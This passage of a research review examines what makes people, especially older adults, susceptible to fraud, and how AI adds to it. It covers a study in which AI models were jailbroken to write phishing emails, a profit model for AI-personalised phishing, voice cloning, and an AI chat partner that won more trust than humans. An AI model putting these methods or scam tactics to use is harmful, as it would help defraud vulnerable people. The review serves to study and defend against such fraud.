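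The autopsies and the APOE results are consistent with this explanation. But a single round of cognitive testing doesn't fully measure a person's decline, so some of the association that remains after the adjustment may still be due to ordinary cognitive loss.

The questionnaire could produce part of the link. Its statements include "I answer the telephone whenever it rings" and "If something sounds too good to be true, it usually is", according to Penn Memory Center. Agreeing with the first raises the susceptibility score, and agreeing with the second lowers it. Someone who misunderstood the questions and answered at random would average 4 on the seven-point scale, and in the 2025 study a score of 3.6 was enough to put a person in the top tenth. Confusion about the questions could therefore look like susceptibility to scams, and confusion is also an early symptom of dementia.

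Sergeyev and colleagues used a version of the same scale in Omaha and found that people with better judgement on a practical test scored as more susceptible (r = 0.24). This would be stronger evidence of an artefact if higher scores meant greater susceptibility, as the paper says. However, the average score was 25 out of 35, or about 5 per question, whereas the Chicago average was 2.67 and the highest score among 1,092 people there was 5.2. The most likely explanation is that the Omaha scores ran in the opposite direction, which would mean that people with better judgement were less susceptible, as one would expect.

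Relatives' reports in Omaha support that reading. People who scored higher on the judgement test were less likely to have fallen, or nearly fallen, for a scam since the pandemic began.

In *Subjective Age Moderates the Relationship Between Global Cognition and Susceptibility to Scams*, Weissberger, Lim and colleagues (2023) tested 65 people. Lower cognition went with higher self-reported susceptibility, except among people who felt particularly young for their age. Feeling young might protect people, or it might make them less willing to admit to a weakness when asked.

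In the Chicago data, less educated people scored as more susceptible. But Leguizamon and colleagues cite a four-year study of older people in which the more educated were more likely to become fraud victims. Educated people may have more money and receive more offers, or they may be more willing to report fraud. Whatever the reason, the mismatch is another sign that the susceptibility scale is not a good substitute for a record of who loses money.

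In a later experiment by the Chicago team, the scale did predict behavior: people with higher scores were more likely to engage with a fake government agency. *Experiment Shows Many Seniors Falling Prey to 'Impostor Scams'* reports that 14% of the people taken in had dementia, the same share as among those who ignored the approach, so cognitive disease was not the main factor.

Cognitive decline probably makes some people easier to deceive, especially after about 75. Early Alzheimer's disease may add to this before anyone notices a memory problem. The questionnaires probably exaggerate both effects somewhat. Researchers could better test whether cognitive decline causes susceptibility by measuring both every year to see which changes first.

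Even in the Chicago data, general cognition accounts for only 7% to 9% of the variation in susceptibility scores, so a memory test would be a poor way to identify the users an AI system could most easily deceive. Few working overseers are over 75, so most of this evidence has little bearing on them. The findings on specific knowledge are more relevant, because a reviewer may know a lot about software and never have seen the kind of deception an AI system uses.

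## How do loneliness, mood and circumstances matter?

General cognition explains little of the variation in susceptibility to fraud, so most of it must have other causes. Researchers have looked at circumstances such as loneliness, depression and money trouble, and at people's state when the fraudster contacts them. Depression and loneliness are modestly associated with being defrauded, but it isn't clear whether loneliness comes before the fraud or after it. Fewer studies examine the moment of contact, but some of those are experiments, which can show causation.

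### Depression and unmet social needs

The best evidence that low mood comes before fraud is from the Health and Retirement Study. *Is Psychological Vulnerability Related to the Experience of Fraud in Older Adults?* (2013) used 4,400 participants' answers from 2008. It looked particularly at psychologically vulnerable people, who had both symptoms of depression and unmet social needs, such as a lack of companionship. But the participants answered questions about their mood and past fraud at the same time, so the data can't show whether someone was depressed before a fraud or became depressed because of it.

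*Psychological and Functional Vulnerability Predicts Fraud Cases in Older Adults* (Lichtenberg, Sugarman and colleagues, 2016) followed participants for four years, and about 4.3% reported a new case of fraud. That is roughly 200 people out of 4,661, the sample size that appears in *Psychosocial characteristics of victims of special fraud among Japanese older adults*. People with more symptoms of depression were more likely to become victims, and the most vulnerable people were more than twice as likely as others. If the rate among the others was about 4%, the rate among the most vulnerable was above 8%, so around nine in ten of them reported no fraud in four years.

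The order of events is consistent with depression making people easier to defraud, but doesn't prove it. An illness or a bereavement could make someone depressed and also leave them handling money alone for the first time. Depressed people may also be more likely to remember a bad experience and report it.

In this four-year study, more educated people and younger participants were more likely to become victims. According to the Japanese paper, the researchers explained the effect of age by suggesting that people worried about their coming retirement take more risks with money. The paper also describes another analysis of the same American survey, in which victims had less education than other people but again had more symptoms of depression. Depression therefore looks like a steadier predictor than education. However, *Exploring the Risks and Consequences of Elder Fraud Victimization* (2017)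 compared the survey's 2008, 2010 and 2012 rounds and found no single predictor that was reliable in all three.

### Loneliness and company

Feeling lonely seems to matter more than being alone. DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors*, surveyed 823 people aged 60 and over from households that had sent money to mail fraudsters in envelopes that US postal inspectors intercepted. The respondents were 78 on average and reported an average of 7.6 frauds in the past year.

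The survey measured loneliness by how often people felt left out, isolated or short of companionship. Each extra point on the three-point scale was associated with 46% more frauds. Financially fragile people reported 30% more frauds than people who could cover an emergency. People who had recently bought both lottery tickets and scratch cards reported 50% more than people who had bought neither.

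People who lived with others, on the other hand, reported as many frauds as people who lived alone, and frequent contact with friends and family made no clear difference. Those who regularly asked someone they trusted for advice about money didn't report less fraud either, and in one version of the analysis they reported slightly more. DeLiema and colleagues suggest that victims may hide an offer from the people around them, or may have heard about it from a friend. People may also start asking relatives for advice after they have lost money.

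*Who Is Next?*, a Japanese study, similarly reports that victims of fictitious bills, fake loan guarantees and fake refunds tended to live with family and to feel lonely.

The American survey has no comparison group of people who had never paid a fraudster, so it can show what goes with frequent fraud among victims but not what makes someone a victim. About a third of the respondents reported no fraud in the past year, although inspectors had intercepted an envelope from each address. Some of those payments were more than a year old, and a different member of the household may have filled in the survey. Some respondents may also have forgotten the fraud or never recognised it.

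Both surveys measured loneliness and fraud at a single point in time, so the loneliness may have followed the fraud. This is quite plausible, because victims often fall out with their families, according to research that Ueno and colleagues cite.

In *Vulnerability to Financial Scams Among Older Adults*, Beach, Czaja and colleagues (2020) avoided part of this problem by asking about imaginary offers rather than past losses. They recruited 720 people aged 60 and over to read six scam scenarios, including an investment, a sweepstake and a request for Medicare details, and rate the credibility of each from 1 to 10. In preliminary results from about 500 people, those who were lonelier, more isolated, more depressed or more impulsive found the scams more credible.

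A past fraud is unlikely to explain that result, since it would probably make people warier of such offers. But the study was cross-sectional at this stage, and people with weaker memory and reasoning also found the scams more credible, so cognitive decline could make a person both lonelier and more credulous. The scoring is also strict. A rating of 5 out of 10 counts as fully vulnerable, so a person who was unsure about all six offers would get the maximum score. And because every scenario was a scam, we can't tell from the ratings whether people who gave low ones could recognize a scam or were wary of any offer.

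Mosafer, Soltani and colleagues (2024), in *Factors associated with financial exploitation in older adults*, reviewed 26 studies and concluded that cognitive function, depression and social support were the key predictors. Most of the studies were cross-sectional, so they don't show whether these factors came before or after the exploitation. The review also covered financial exploitation in general, where a lack of social support may matter for a different reason: an isolated person has nobody to notice that a caregiver is taking money.

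### A fake government agency

If lonely people were easier to deceive in general, more of them should have fallen for a convincing phone call. Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, with 644 people from the Chicago project (average age nearly 86). They invented a "US Retirement Protection Task Force" and sent each person two letters about a possible breach of their account. They also emailed the 223 people whose email addresses they had. A live agent then phoned each person up to two times, described suspicious activity on a file connected with Social Security and Medicare, and asked whether the person had authorised it.

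The researchers didn't ask for separate consent beforehand, since a warning would have spoiled the test. They planned to explain the deception afterwards. They sorted people into three groups by their response.

| Response | People | Average loneliness score | Financial literacy | Had dementia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't answer or call back | 441 (68.5%) | 2.3 | 75% | 14% |
| Spoke to the agent but was sceptical | 97 (15.1%) | 2.2 | 80% | 4% |
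| Raised no doubts or gave information | 106 (16.4%) | 2.3 | 73% | 14% |

The 16.4% in the last row understates how persuasive the call was, because most people never spoke to the agent. Of the 203 who did, just over half fell for it. Among people who rang the number themselves after getting the letter or email, 12 out of 17 fell for it.

Loneliness, symptoms of depression, the size of a person's social network and trust in other people made no measurable difference. The people who fell for the call did have lower financial literacy and less awareness of scams than the sceptics.

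The result for loneliness conflicts with the Better Business Bureau survey, in which lonelier people were more likely to respond to threats and to pay. Fraud may have caused some of the loneliness found in surveys of victims. Yu and colleagues avoided that problem by studying people whom the project already assessed regularly, whether or not anyone had defrauded them. Another explanation is that loneliness matters when the fraudster offers company. The agent in Chicago made a routine enquiry, used no high-pressure tactics and didn't try to befriend anyone. The experiment could also have missed a small effect, since each group that spoke to the agent had only about 100 people.

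The study also defined falling for a scam loosely, counting anyone who politely confirmed that they hadn't changed their account, even if they would have refused to go further. About 12% of the 644 participants gave some personal information, and nearly 5% gave the last four digits of their Social Security number. The study included no genuine calls for comparison, so some of the sceptics may have been just as wary of a real one.

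### Stress, excitement and anger

People who lose money to scams tend to have had a stressful year. Williams, Choi-Allum and colleagues (2022), in *A MOMENT'S NOTICE*, describe an AARP survey that screened more than 9,000 American adults of all ages and found that 15% had lost money to a scam in the past year. The researchers then questioned 3,280 people in more detail. The 1,085 who had lost money reported stronger emotions than the others and more stressful life events, with an average of 4.0 compared with 1.9.

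However, victims had also encountered 58% more frauds, so exposure may explain part of the difference. Losing money can itself cause stressful events, such as debt or a family quarrel. And people who know they fell for a scam may look back for something that explains it.

Kircanski, Notthoff and colleagues (2017), in *Emotional Arousal May Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older and Younger Adults*, avoided these problems by inducing the emotion themselves. In the study, 116 people aged 65 to 85 and 115 aged 30 to 40 played a computer game in which reacting quickly won money or prevented a loss. The researchers rigged the game in three ways.

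To excite people, the researchers started each round with a large loss, such as $5, followed by a run of small wins with applause or the sound of a cash register. To make people angry or frustrated, they started with a large win and then took the money back little by little, with boos and buzzers. A third group played for almost nothing, without sound effects, and stayed calm. After each of eight rounds, participants spent 30 seconds looking at an advertisement that the FTC had judged misleading, such as one that exaggerated how much fuel a car product would save. They then rated how much they believed the advertisement and how likely they were to buy the product.

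Excited people and angry people were both more eager to buy than calm people, but they didn't believe the advertisements any more. If that is right, strong emotion can make people act on an offer without making it more convincing, and a study that measured only belief would miss the effect.

The result comes from the 139 participants who reported the intended emotion, and the effect was weaker among the other 92. Leaving out the others undermines the random assignment, because people who get worked up over a game may also differ in other ways, such as how much they like shopping. Kircanski and colleagues say they fixed the cut-off for inclusion in advance, but they calculated it from the participants' own ratings. The emotion also faded in the second half of the game, and nobody spent any money.

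The experiment found no sign that emotion affects older people more. Older participants were more interested in buying overall, but excitement and anger increased their interest by about as much as they did for younger people. The overall age difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for short-term memory, processing speed and vocabulary. However, Stanford University's *Financial fraud targeting older adults often involves appeals to emotions* quotes Ian Gotlib, one of the researchers, as saying that emotionally aroused older adults may be more susceptible to scammers than younger people are.

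The experiment also provides little evidence about threats. A caller who threatens a pensioner with arrest relies on fear, which the experiment did not try to induce. Fear and anger are both unpleasant, but they can have opposite effects on judgement. Kircanski and colleagues cite work by Lerner and colleagues in which angry people became more optimistic about risks and fearful people became less optimistic.

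In *The Connection Between Deception Detection and Financial Exploitation*, too, differences in belief didn't always lead to differences in giving. Participants judged whether emotional pleas were sincere, including some by murderers who were lying, and decided how much to donate. Older people were more inclined to believe the pleas, and people who believed them more readily gave the liars more. But older and younger people gave the liars similar amounts overall, around $31. The researchers suggest that something else, such as poor financial literacy among the young, may have offset the effect of older people's greater belief.

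A general difficulty in managing emotions may matter less than the emotion of the moment. *Psychological Processes of Telecommunications Fraud* surveyed university students, most of them women, and found that victims had more trouble managing their emotions than other students. But this trouble did not independently predict who had been defrauded, whereas gullibility and a weak interest in finding out the truth did. The survey took place after the frauds, so even these two traits could partly reflect how the experience changed victims' views of themselves.

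### Deliberation, trust and understanding other people

*Fraud Susceptibility Across Adulthood* (Walzak, 2023), a doctoral thesis at Simon Fraser University in Canada, tested several of these influences at once. It compared 76 people aged 17 to 35, mostly students, with 46 people aged 59 to 96. Participants reviewed five fraudulent and five legitimate items, including television advertisements, emails and voice messages, and rated how likely they would be to take up each offer and how likely each sender was to be misleading them.

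The last two rows of the table show discrimination and caution, calculated with the formulas from each group's average rates. Walzak's own scores use a different scale but differ between the groups in the same direction.

| | Younger adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|
| Scams they caught | 57% | 76% |
| Honest offers they wrongly flagged | 38% | 32% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.48 | 1.17 |
| Caution (c; negative means more suspicious) | +0.06 | −0.12 |

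The older group was better than the younger group at telling scams from honest offers, and was also more cautious. Walzak presents this caution as a downside of their better performance, but the downside is hard to see, because they wrongly flagged no more honest offers than the younger group did. Four of the 46 older people were cautious without distinguishing scams from honest offers at all, rating all ten items as definitely fraudulent.

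This doesn't show that people get better at spotting scams as they age. The older participants were healthy volunteers, and their education and experience differed from those of the students, whose average age was 20. Ten items are also very few for measuring how well anyone can tell what is a scam and what isn't.

People who said they generally trusted others were better at telling scams from honest offers, especially in the younger group, and were less interested in the scams. People with little trust were more inclined to call everything fraudulent. Walzak suggests that trusting people may have healthier relationships and so better social skills. The result is a reason not to equate trust with gullibility. In the Chicago experiment, the people who fell for the call were about as trusting as the sceptics.

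Walzak also measured *theory of mind*, the ability to understand what other people think and feel. People who were better at working out others' thoughts and intentions were better at telling scams from honest offers (β = 0.21). Someone one standard deviation better at this skill scored about a fifth of a standard deviation higher on telling them apart. People who were better at recognising others' emotions were less willing to take up the fraudulent offers (β = −0.33). General cognition stopped predicting either outcome once the analysis included these skills, trust and deliberation time.

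This result fits Boyle and colleagues' proposal that early Alzheimer's disease may damage the ability to detect bad intentions before ordinary tests show a decline. But it comes from 122 people, and Walzak believes nobody had studied theory of mind and fraud this way before, so it needs repeating.

Finally, the thesis recorded how long people took to answer. Younger adults who took longer were better at telling scams from honest offers (r = 0.53, after an adjustment for processing speed), but among older adults there was almost no relationship (r = 0.05). Older adults took about 21 seconds on average, versus 12 for younger adults, and much of the extra time may have been normal slowing rather than extra thought. However, older adults who spent longer deciding whether to take up an offer were less keen on the fraudulent ones (r = −0.46).

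Walzak measured how long people took but didn't control it. Careful people may both take longer and make better decisions, in which case forcing a hasty person to wait might do nothing. Trials of delays would be needed to find out whether they work. If haste does harm judgement, the problem also applies to overseers who are in a hurry, such as one with 200 requests to approve before lunch.

### How a scam creates these conditions

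Scams are often designed to leave people excited, hurried or alone, so a fraudster doesn't have to wait for a target who is already in that state. Shang and colleagues, drawing on Fischer and colleagues, list four common features of online fraud: the bait of high returns, claims to be official, the use of liking and favours, and an opportunity that is scarce or about to expire. More generally, these scams rely on authority, urgency, secrecy and small commitments.

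Many scams begin with a claim of authority because someone who believes, for example, that the caller works for the government has less reason to check each later request. Official names and logos are easy to copy. The Chicago researchers got results with an agency that didn't exist, and they expect a fraudster using a real agency's name to do better.

Urgency leaves less time for checking and stirs up emotion. Kircanski and colleagues cite an analysis of undercover recordings in which fraudsters claimed that a product was in short supply and talked about the wealth it would bring. They also cite research on sellers of bogus annuities, who were trained to get customers into a highly emotional state before closing the sale. This might work because, according to *Victimization mechanisms and countermeasures in telecom network fraud*, the more attractive a benefit feels, the smaller the risk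 seems. In a romance scam the benefit is affection, which the fraudster supplies through compliments and concern. That gives the fraudster particular influence over a lonely person, which may be why loneliness predicts losses in some scams and not in others.

Secrecy cuts the target off from anyone who might object. According to DeLiema and colleagues, fraudsters persuade people to keep the relationship secret and to lie to bank staff about what a payment is for. When it comes to the scam, a person with a large family can therefore be as isolated as a widow who lives alone. This may explain why having company protected people so little in the survey of mail fraud victims.

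When a fraudster starts by asking for a small commitment, the target never faces the whole decision at once. The agent in Chicago first asked people whether they had authorised a change, a question almost anyone would answer. Saying no is harmless, and it makes the caller seem like an ally against an unknown thief. Requests for personal information then come more easily. Fewer people comply at each step, but a fraudster needs only those who reach the last one. Of the 644 people in the experiment, 106 raised no doubts or cooperated in some way, about 77 gave personal information and about 30 gave part of their Social Security number.

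People who have paid once often pay again. The postal inspectors' original list had 16,903 usable entries but only 2,857 different addresses, or about six intercepted payments per address over 17 months.

Most of this evidence shows that fraudsters use these tactics, not that the tactics work, because recordings and victims' accounts rarely include the calls that failed. Honest organisations also use some of these tactics. A bank's real fraud department rings unexpectedly, claims authority and asks the customer to act quickly.

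### Why screening individuals works poorly

Only a small minority of people fall victim to fraud in any one year. So even if loneliness, depression, weak memory and money trouble are all associated with it, a fairly good test that combined them to decide whom to protect would mostly flag people who won't be defrauded that year.

Suppose fraudsters will defraud 56 out of 1,000 people in the coming year, which is close to the annual estimate for older Americans. A test correctly classifies 70% of future victims and 70% of everyone else. It flags 39 of the 56 future victims, but also 283 of the other 944 people. Only 39 of the 322 people it flags, or about 12%, are future victims.

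In general, if a share *p* of people will become victims and the test is right for a share *a* of both groups, the share of flagged people who are future victims is:

*ap* / [*ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*)]

The next table shows what happens with better tests when *p* is 0.056.

| Test is right for | Victims it flags | Victims it misses | Others it flags | Share of flagged people who are victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
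| 70% | 39 | 17 | 283 | 12% |
| 80% | 45 | 11 | 189 | 19% |
| 90% | 50 | 6 | 94 | 35% |
| 94.4% | 53 | 3 | 53 | 50% |

The test would have to be right more than 94% of the time before most of the people it flagged were future victims. Nothing in the research on fraud comes near that. The six-question financial vulnerability scale that Leguizamon and colleagues tested was about as accurate as the 70% example. It flagged 63% of the people who later reported fraud and cleared 71% of the rest.

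In the 70% example, people flagged by such a test are nearly five times as likely to become victims as people who pass (12% against 2.5%). That is good enough for deciding who should get an extra leaflet or a phone call from a volunteer, because a mistake does almost no harm. The test is a poor basis for blocking someone's payments or telling their children, since about seven out of every eight people it flagged would not become victims.

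A test also measures people only on the day they take it. Depression can lift and return, a spouse can die, and a broken boiler can use up someone's savings. Someone who passed in January may be in a very different state when a fraudster calls in June.

A fraudster can use a much less accurate test than a bank can. Calling only the people whom the 70% test flags would raise the success rate from 5.6% to 12%, and the 283 wasted calls would cost very little.

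## What has AI added to fraud against older people?

A fraudster loses little on each failed call, and AI could reduce that loss further. It could also make each approach more convincing, or let one criminal keep up long conversations with many people at once. The evidence for these three changes is uneven. Researchers have measured large time savings from using AI to produce personalised emails. In one small study, AI-written emails fooled people at universities as often as an expert's email did, but the main study of older people did not make this comparison. For long conversations, the best evidence is a week-long experiment with 22 people.

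In all of these frauds, a criminal chooses the target and uses AI as a tool, which is different from an AI system manipulating its own users.

### What the official figures count

In 2025, people aged 60 and over filed 3,143 complaints that the FBI classed as "AI related", and reported losing $352 million. That is 1.6% of the complaints from this age group and about 4.5% of its losses. The average loss was about $112,000, nearly three times the average for all complaints from older people. The FBI didn't use this label in 2023 or 2024, so the figures can't show whether the problem is growing.

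AARP's *New FBI Report* puts the $352 million under the heading "AI-driven fraud", but the figure covers any complaint that mentions AI. Someone who lost money on a fake trading platform that advertised an "AI-powered" strategy could count, even if people wrote the entire sales pitch. This could matter a lot, because investment scams account for 71% of the AI-related losses across all ages. It might also explain the high average loss, since investment scams take far more from each older victim than most other scams.

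The figures also miss people who never noticed the AI. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in South-East Asia, many of them trafficking survivors whom gangs had forced to work there. The compounds specialise in "romance-baiting", in which a scammer builds a friendship or romance over weeks and then steers the victim towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT daily.

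Yet only 2.7% of romance complaints and 6% of investment complaints to the FBI in 2025 mentioned AI. The FBI takes the small share of investment losses reported as linked to AI as a sign that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. The interviews make that plausible, but the share would also be small if most investment scams didn't use AI.

### AI-written phishing emails

Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers, one to three each, from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked on a link, a rate of 4.5% per email. Because the sample is small, the true share of people who would click could be from about 6% to 18%.

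The researchers call these 12 people "compromised", but the link only led to a page that explained the study, and nobody lost money. One of the 12, a retired physician aged 85, told the researchers about a recent real scam that failed only because the bank refused to make the payment.

The study tested only older people and only AI-written emails, so it can't show whether older people are more vulnerable to these emails than younger people, or whether AI made the emails more effective. The volunteers also knew they had joined a study of emails, which may have made them warier than usual.

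AI models varied widely in how often they refused to write such emails. Of the 91 emails from Meta's models, 8 got a click, compared with 3 of 83 from Grok and none of 33 from OpenAI's GPT. These samples are too small to rank the models by click rate. If each email had a 4.5% chance of getting a click, a set of 33 would get none about one time in five.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, did compare AI with human writers. The researchers recruited 101 people, mostly through university campuses and mailing lists, and divided them into four groups of about 25. For one group, an AI tool searched the web for each person's work and interests and then wrote an email based on them, such as an invitation to collaborate on research. About 54% of that group clicked the link.

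AI emails and an email by human experts each got clicks from 54% of recipients. AI emails that a person had checked and sometimes edited got 56%, and an ordinary scam email got 12%. With groups of 25, the true rates for the AI and expert emails could differ by 20 percentage points or more.

The gap between 54% and 12% is too large to be chance, but it may be due more to the emails' relevance than to their writing. The experts' email offered research jobs to people at universities. The scam email mentioned a research seminar, but it began as real spam, which the researchers toned down until email providers stopped blocking it. A more relevant offer would probably have done better whoever wrote it. The AI tool added the ability to find a relevant offer for each person without human help.

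The 54% from 2024 and the 11% from 2025 come from studies that differed in too many ways to show whether older people are harder to fool or whether AI models have become safer. The university group got emails about their own field, after the researchers had told them to expect targeted marketing. The older volunteers got more general offers, including a free coffee at a charity event. The two studies also used different AI models and sent different numbers of emails to each person.

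### The cost of each approach

The researchers in the 2024 study timed themselves doing the AI tool's job by hand for four people. They took an average of 23 minutes to find information about each person and another 10 to write the email. The AI tool did both for about four cents.

They then estimated what a phisher would earn per hour, over and above an ordinary wage:

profit per hour = (60 / *t*) × (*pqm* − *C*) − *w*

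Here *t* is the minutes of human work per email, *p* is the chance of a click, *q* is the chance that a click leads to a theft, *m* is the amount stolen, *C* is the running cost per email and *w* is the hourly wage the phisher gives up. The table uses the researchers' middle estimate for *q* (2.35%), a theft of $136 and an average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour.

| | Ordinary scam email | Expert's email | AI-written email |
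|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| Human work per email | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 minute |
| Running cost per email | $0.01 | $0.01 | $0.05 |
| Profit per hour | −$4 | −$2 | $95 |

An AI-written email brings in an average of $1.72 (0.538 × 0.0235 × $136), or $1.67 after the running cost. At 60 emails an hour, that is about $100, or $95 after the wage. The expert's email brings in almost the same amount, so nearly all of the difference in hourly profit comes from the time each email takes.

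However, the 30 minutes for the expert's email is misleading, because the experts wrote one email and sent it to everyone in their group. Spread over 25 people, half an hour is 1.2 minutes each, and the same formula then gives a profit of about $80 an hour, not far behind AI. Heiding and colleagues expect that a single email would work less well on a larger and more varied group, which is reasonable, but they didn't test it.

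Mass emails were already cheap because a criminal can write one message and send it to a million addresses. AI makes a much bigger difference to personalised emails, which used to take half an hour of work per target and can now cost almost as little as spam. The researchers estimate that such a tool costs about $16,000 to build, which a phisher would recover after targeting roughly 10,000 people on the assumptions above.

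Some of those assumptions are weak. The figure for *q* comes from legitimate marketing, because the researchers found no credible estimate for fraud. They also left out the work of turning a click into money, which is most of the work in many scams. The profit also depends heavily on the click rate. At the 4.5% that Heiding and Lermen found among older people, each email would bring in about 14 cents, leaving almost no profit. But a phisher who sent everyone the same email would spend much less than a minute on each, and could steal far more than $136 from some older victims.

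If contacting people became cheaper, fraud could increase even if each attempt were less convincing. A gang that contacted ten times as many people, with half the success rate, would have five times as many victims, even if people were no more susceptible than before.

### Cloned voices

Scammers have long called older people pretending to be a grandchild who urgently needs money, and a cloned voice could make the call more convincing. The FBI says victims reported losing just over $5 million to these "distress" scams in 2025, less than 1% of the $893 million in AI-related losses across all ages.

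In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 people and played short clips to 604 listeners in two experiments. In one, listeners heard two clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, they said yes about 80% of the time. The typical listener said yes to only 11% of the pairs from two different people with similar voices, so listeners weren't just saying yes to everything.

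In the other experiment, listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real. They correctly judged 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices. That gives a discrimination score (d′) of about 0.7, where 0 means guessing.

The listener's age made no measurable difference in either experiment. But the average listener was 35 and the oldest was 77, so the experiments probably included too few older people to reveal a decline that starts late in life.

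Herrmann and Cui (2025), in *Impaired Prosodic Processing but Not Hearing Function*, found that listeners aged 53 to 79 were clearly worse than listeners in their twenties and thirties at telling computer-generated speech from human speech. In their largest experiment, with 161 people, the gap in d′, a measure of how well listeners told the two apart, was about one standard deviation. Hearing loss didn't seem to be the main reason, because the gap remained when the researchers removed the high frequencies that older people often can't hear. People who were better at recognising emotion from tone of voice were also better at identifying computer-generated speech.

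These listeners heard generic voices from an older Google system, which younger people could identify as synthetic fairly well. Both sets of results could be right if the age gap shrinks as synthetic voices improve and younger people lose the clues they relied on. A test of current voice clones with enough listeners over 70 would show whether the gap has shrunk.

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used scripts from typical scam calls instead of neutral sentences. Its 22 listeners correctly judged whether a voice was human or AI 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The paper reports a d′ near zero, but that would mean about 50% correct, and 37.5% implies a d′ of around −0.6. A negative d′ means that listeners noticed a difference between the voices but drew the wrong conclusion from it. The study used only two human speakers, both reading from a script,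 and they may have sounded less natural than the software.

None of these experiments closely resembles a call from a grandchild, because the listeners didn't know the speakers. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* cautions that a clone may be less convincing to someone who knows the original voice well. But *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites a study in which people who knew a professor detected a clone of the professor's voice only 37% of the time. A grandmother should know her grandchild's voice better than those people knew the professor's, but she may be half awake and frightened, and nobody has told her that the voice might be fake.

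Knowing the person may still help someone check whether a call is real. LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues (2025), in *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults*, held focus groups with 37 people aged 65 and over, who often relied on people they trusted to help them detect scams. A scammer who clones a grandchild's voice exploits that trust, but the target can still hang up and ring the real grandchild.

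### Long conversations

Romance-baiting takes a lot of labour because it depends on weeks of friendly messages. Gressel and colleagues found that 87% of the about 300 staff in one operation in Myanmar made first contact with targets or built their trust. Senior staff took over when it was time to take the money.

To find out whether AI could do the trust-building, the researchers asked volunteers to text two partners every day for a week. The volunteers believed both were human, but one was an AI system using models from Anthropic and OpenAI that newer ones have since replaced. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The 22 people who finished the study trusted the AI partner more (p = 0.007), and 46% installed the app when the AI asked, compared with 18% when the human did.

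Those percentages represent ten people and four people. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time if the four who did what the human asked were all among the ten who did what the AI asked, and about 18% of the time if none of them were. The partners also recommended different apps, a productivity app for the AI and a puzzle game for the human, and some volunteers may have preferred one to the other.

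The human partners were people from a university, not scammers, who had six hours of training and took part as one of their work duties. Volunteers sent most of their messages to the AI partner, and several described it as attentive and caring. The experiment therefore shows that an AI system can keep up a convincing friendship for a week and may do it better than a novice. It doesn't show whether an AI system would do better than an experienced criminal. The volunteers had also agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas a real target can ignore the first message. They ranged in age from 18 to over 65, but the group was too small to compare older people with younger ones.

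When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly said which. The researchers attributed this to hindsight bias, but that can't explain how the volunteers picked the right partner. They must have had real clues but not used them, or explained them away, because they had no reason to think that either partner was a machine.

Automatic filters don't seem to catch AI-generated romance scams either. The researchers ran three commercial moderation tools on 250 AI-generated romance-baiting conversations, and the tools correctly identified none of them, though one flagged nearly 98% of fake tax scam conversations. Tax scammers make threats early, while most of a romance scam looks like ordinary friendship until someone mentions an investment.

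In practice, criminals seem to use AI mostly to help human scammers. The insiders described pasting in a victim's messages to get a draft reply, translating messages into languages they didn't speak, and using face-swapping software for short video calls. None reported a scam in which AI handled all of the trust-building. The main obstacle was that trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI models. So the savings that Heiding and colleagues estimated for emails don't necessarily apply to long conversations.

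That could change as AI prices fall or as police raid more compounds. For now, scammers drop targets who have little money, reply slowly or keep raising doubts, and spend their time on those who seem lonely and eager to talk. Cheap automated conversation would give them less reason to drop anyone. People who are more sceptical or have only modest savings might then get weeks of friendly messages from an AI posing as a person.

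## Do the same traits predict who is persuaded by AI?

The traits that predict who falls for fraud might also predict who is persuaded by an AI that does the persuading itself rather than helping a criminal. Few researchers have measured those traits in people talking to an AI, and fewer have recruited people over 65. Their experiments suggest that the habits of thought measured in fraud research only weakly predict who is persuaded, and that age has no consistent effect. How unsure a person is about the particular question seems to matter more than either.

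### The same argument at 21 and at 74

*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 Japanese students, aged 21 on average, with 74 people aged 65 to 83. Each person considered two versions of the trolley problem. In the switch dilemma, pulling a switch diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path.

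Participants rated the sacrifice from 1 (definitely inappropriate) to 6 (definitely appropriate), and said how confident they were and how difficult they had found the decision. An experimenter then played a recording of ChatGPT writing an argument for the opposite view. The argument contained reasons from five perspectives and no emotional appeals. Participants read it aloud and rated the sacrifice again.

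| | Younger adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|
| Changed sides in the switch dilemma | 23% | 39% |
| Changed sides in the footbridge dilemma | 32% | 41% |
| Had used a system such as ChatGPT before | 84% | 12% |

Across both dilemmas, the age difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.08). It was clearer in the switch dilemma, where older people's odds of changing sides were about twice those of younger people, and their ratings also moved further. After the researchers adjusted for IQ, confidence, perceived difficulty, trust in AI and experience with it, older people's odds were 4.6 times as high, although the true figure could be anywhere from 1.4 to 15.

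The adjustment probably widened the gap because the older people were more confident in their first answers. In the switch dilemma, less confident people were more likely to change sides, so the older group's confidence should have made them less likely to do so.

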